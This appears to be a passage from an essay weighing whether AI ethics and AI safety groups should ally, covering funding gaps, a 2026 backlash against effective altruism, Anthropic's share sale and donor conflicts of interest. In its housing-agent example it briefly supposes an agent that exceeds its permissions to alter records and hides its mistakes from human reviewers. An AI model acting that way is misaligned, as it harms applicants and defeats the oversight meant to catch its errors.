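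Researchers who depend on an AI company for their jobs, or for permission to test its models, may hesitate to join a campaign against it. The most capable models are closed to outsiders, and training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the AI researcher David Krueger says many researchers feel they "have to work in industry" to study the best systems. Ethics researchers have often gone without such access, and Leclerc compares them to a restaurant critic who has never been allowed in the kitchen. A law that guaranteed independent testers access to the models would help both the researchers who lack it and those who now depend on a company for it.

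### Positions between union and rivalry

Most of these objections apply to a permanent union and are weaker against looser arrangements. Suppose a city wants an AI agent to process applications for emergency housing. An ethics group fears that the agent will turn away people who qualify, and a safety group fears that it will exceed its permissions and alter records.

The two sides could cooperate on this issue alone. Both might demand that the city publish every serious failure, and then stop working together. This would be an incompletely theorized agreement, in which they agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Neither would have to defend the other's views on extinction or race, but they would have to build trust again for the next campaign.

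They could also divide the labor, with the ethics group checking rejected applications and the safety group testing the agent's security, but then nobody may look at how the two interact. For example, if the safety group recommends strict identity checks to keep out attackers, the agent may start rejecting people who lost their documents along with their homes.

Or they could argue in public. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think confrontation can be productive when it exposes whose evidence counts and how money shapes the debate. The ethics group could ask why the safety group had declared the agent secure without talking to any applicants. The safety group could ask how human reviewers would catch an agent that hid its mistakes. Answering both questions would improve the system. Confrontation stops being useful when one side treats the other as malicious, or dismisses ethics researchers as "AI capability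 deniers".

An ethics group with little money is probably safer cooperating with safety groups on single issues, and criticizing them openly, than joining them in a single coalition. The group can leave before a richer partner changes the demand, and the partner knows the group will object in public. Safety groups can also gain an ally on audits without taking a position on everything else. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would go further and organize the disagreement, through debates or joint red-teaming by people who start from different assumptions.

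### What changed in 2026

Until recently, people asking about a single coalition usually meant one between the two research communities. By 2026, conservatives, unions and faith groups had joined safety advocates behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and many of the same kinds of groups were defending state AI laws. Safety groups could now find broad support without the ethics institutes, which weakened the institutes' bargaining position. A coalition of all these groups would have to include people who disagree about race and gender as well as AI.

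On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction that reached a huge audience. Attacks on AI safety groups followed within days. The US defense department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought Coxon's fear was sincere but described the resignation as part of an organized media strategy.

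Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, sorted more than 10,000 tweets into nine lines of attack, including that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that AI safety belongs to the "woke left". All nine spiked after Coxon resigned. Many of the accounts had ties to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or industry-funded political groups, but some had no known ties, and a few were on the left. Johnston sympathizes with the safety side and chose accounts already spreading the attacks, so the study can identify prominent critics but can't show what share of all criticism came from industry.

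The backlash weakens one argument against union. Safety advocates had kept their distance from AI ethics partly to avoid looking left-wing, but their opponents called them woke anyway. The accusation was easier to make because about 70% of effective altruists lean left, according to a 2024 survey cited in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). A formal alliance might still have made Republican legislators more likely to accept the label. Nolan and Forlini report that some people feared the attacks would break the common ground forming between the parties. But a *Politico* poll that month found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, so concern about AI remained widespread despite the attacks.

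Humanity AI's $500 million pledge gives ethics groups a better chance of joining a coalition without needing a safety donor to pay their staff. Leclerc calls the pledge about four times what Open Philanthropy spends on AI safety in a year, but the foundations promised it over five years. That $100 million a year narrows the funding gap between the two sides, but it is still less than the $130 million that Leclerc expected Open Philanthropy alone to give in 2025.

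The gap may soon widen again. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on November 19, which made many of its employees rich. Shultz expects effective altruists to be prominent among them (*With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, 2026). Torres had predicted in September that the sale would send "billions and billions of dollars" to effective altruism, adding, "That should worry us" (*Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, 2026). No one yet knows how much these shareholders will give, or to whom.

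**Who should lead.** The day Anthropic went public, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism had grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that "humanists" should take the lead. In a related attack in the same magazine in September, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, warned in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs. From the socialist left, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complained that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists.

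Ties between safety advocates and AI companies are easy to find. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025). In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which Leclerc describes as a pair of super PACs, one for each party. These ties don't prove that anyone has softened their demands, and safety-minded people inside a company can also warn the public, as Coxon did.

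There is still a conflict of interest. Suppose a donor holds $1 billion in Anthropic shares and funds a group that campaigns on AI safety. If a court froze the development of new models and the share price fell by 40%, the donor would have $400 million less to give. The group might support the freeze anyway, but its partners would be right to ask about the shares before letting it negotiate on their behalf.

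Gebru had criticized effective altruism's influence on AI four years earlier, and now people who fear extinction were making part of the same complaint. This makes cooperation easier to imagine, because an ethics group could work with safety advocates who take no money from AI companies or their shareholders. But replacing the leaders would not settle what the coalition should ask for, since a humanist who wants to stop superintelligence may care no more about tenant-screening software than an effective altruist does.
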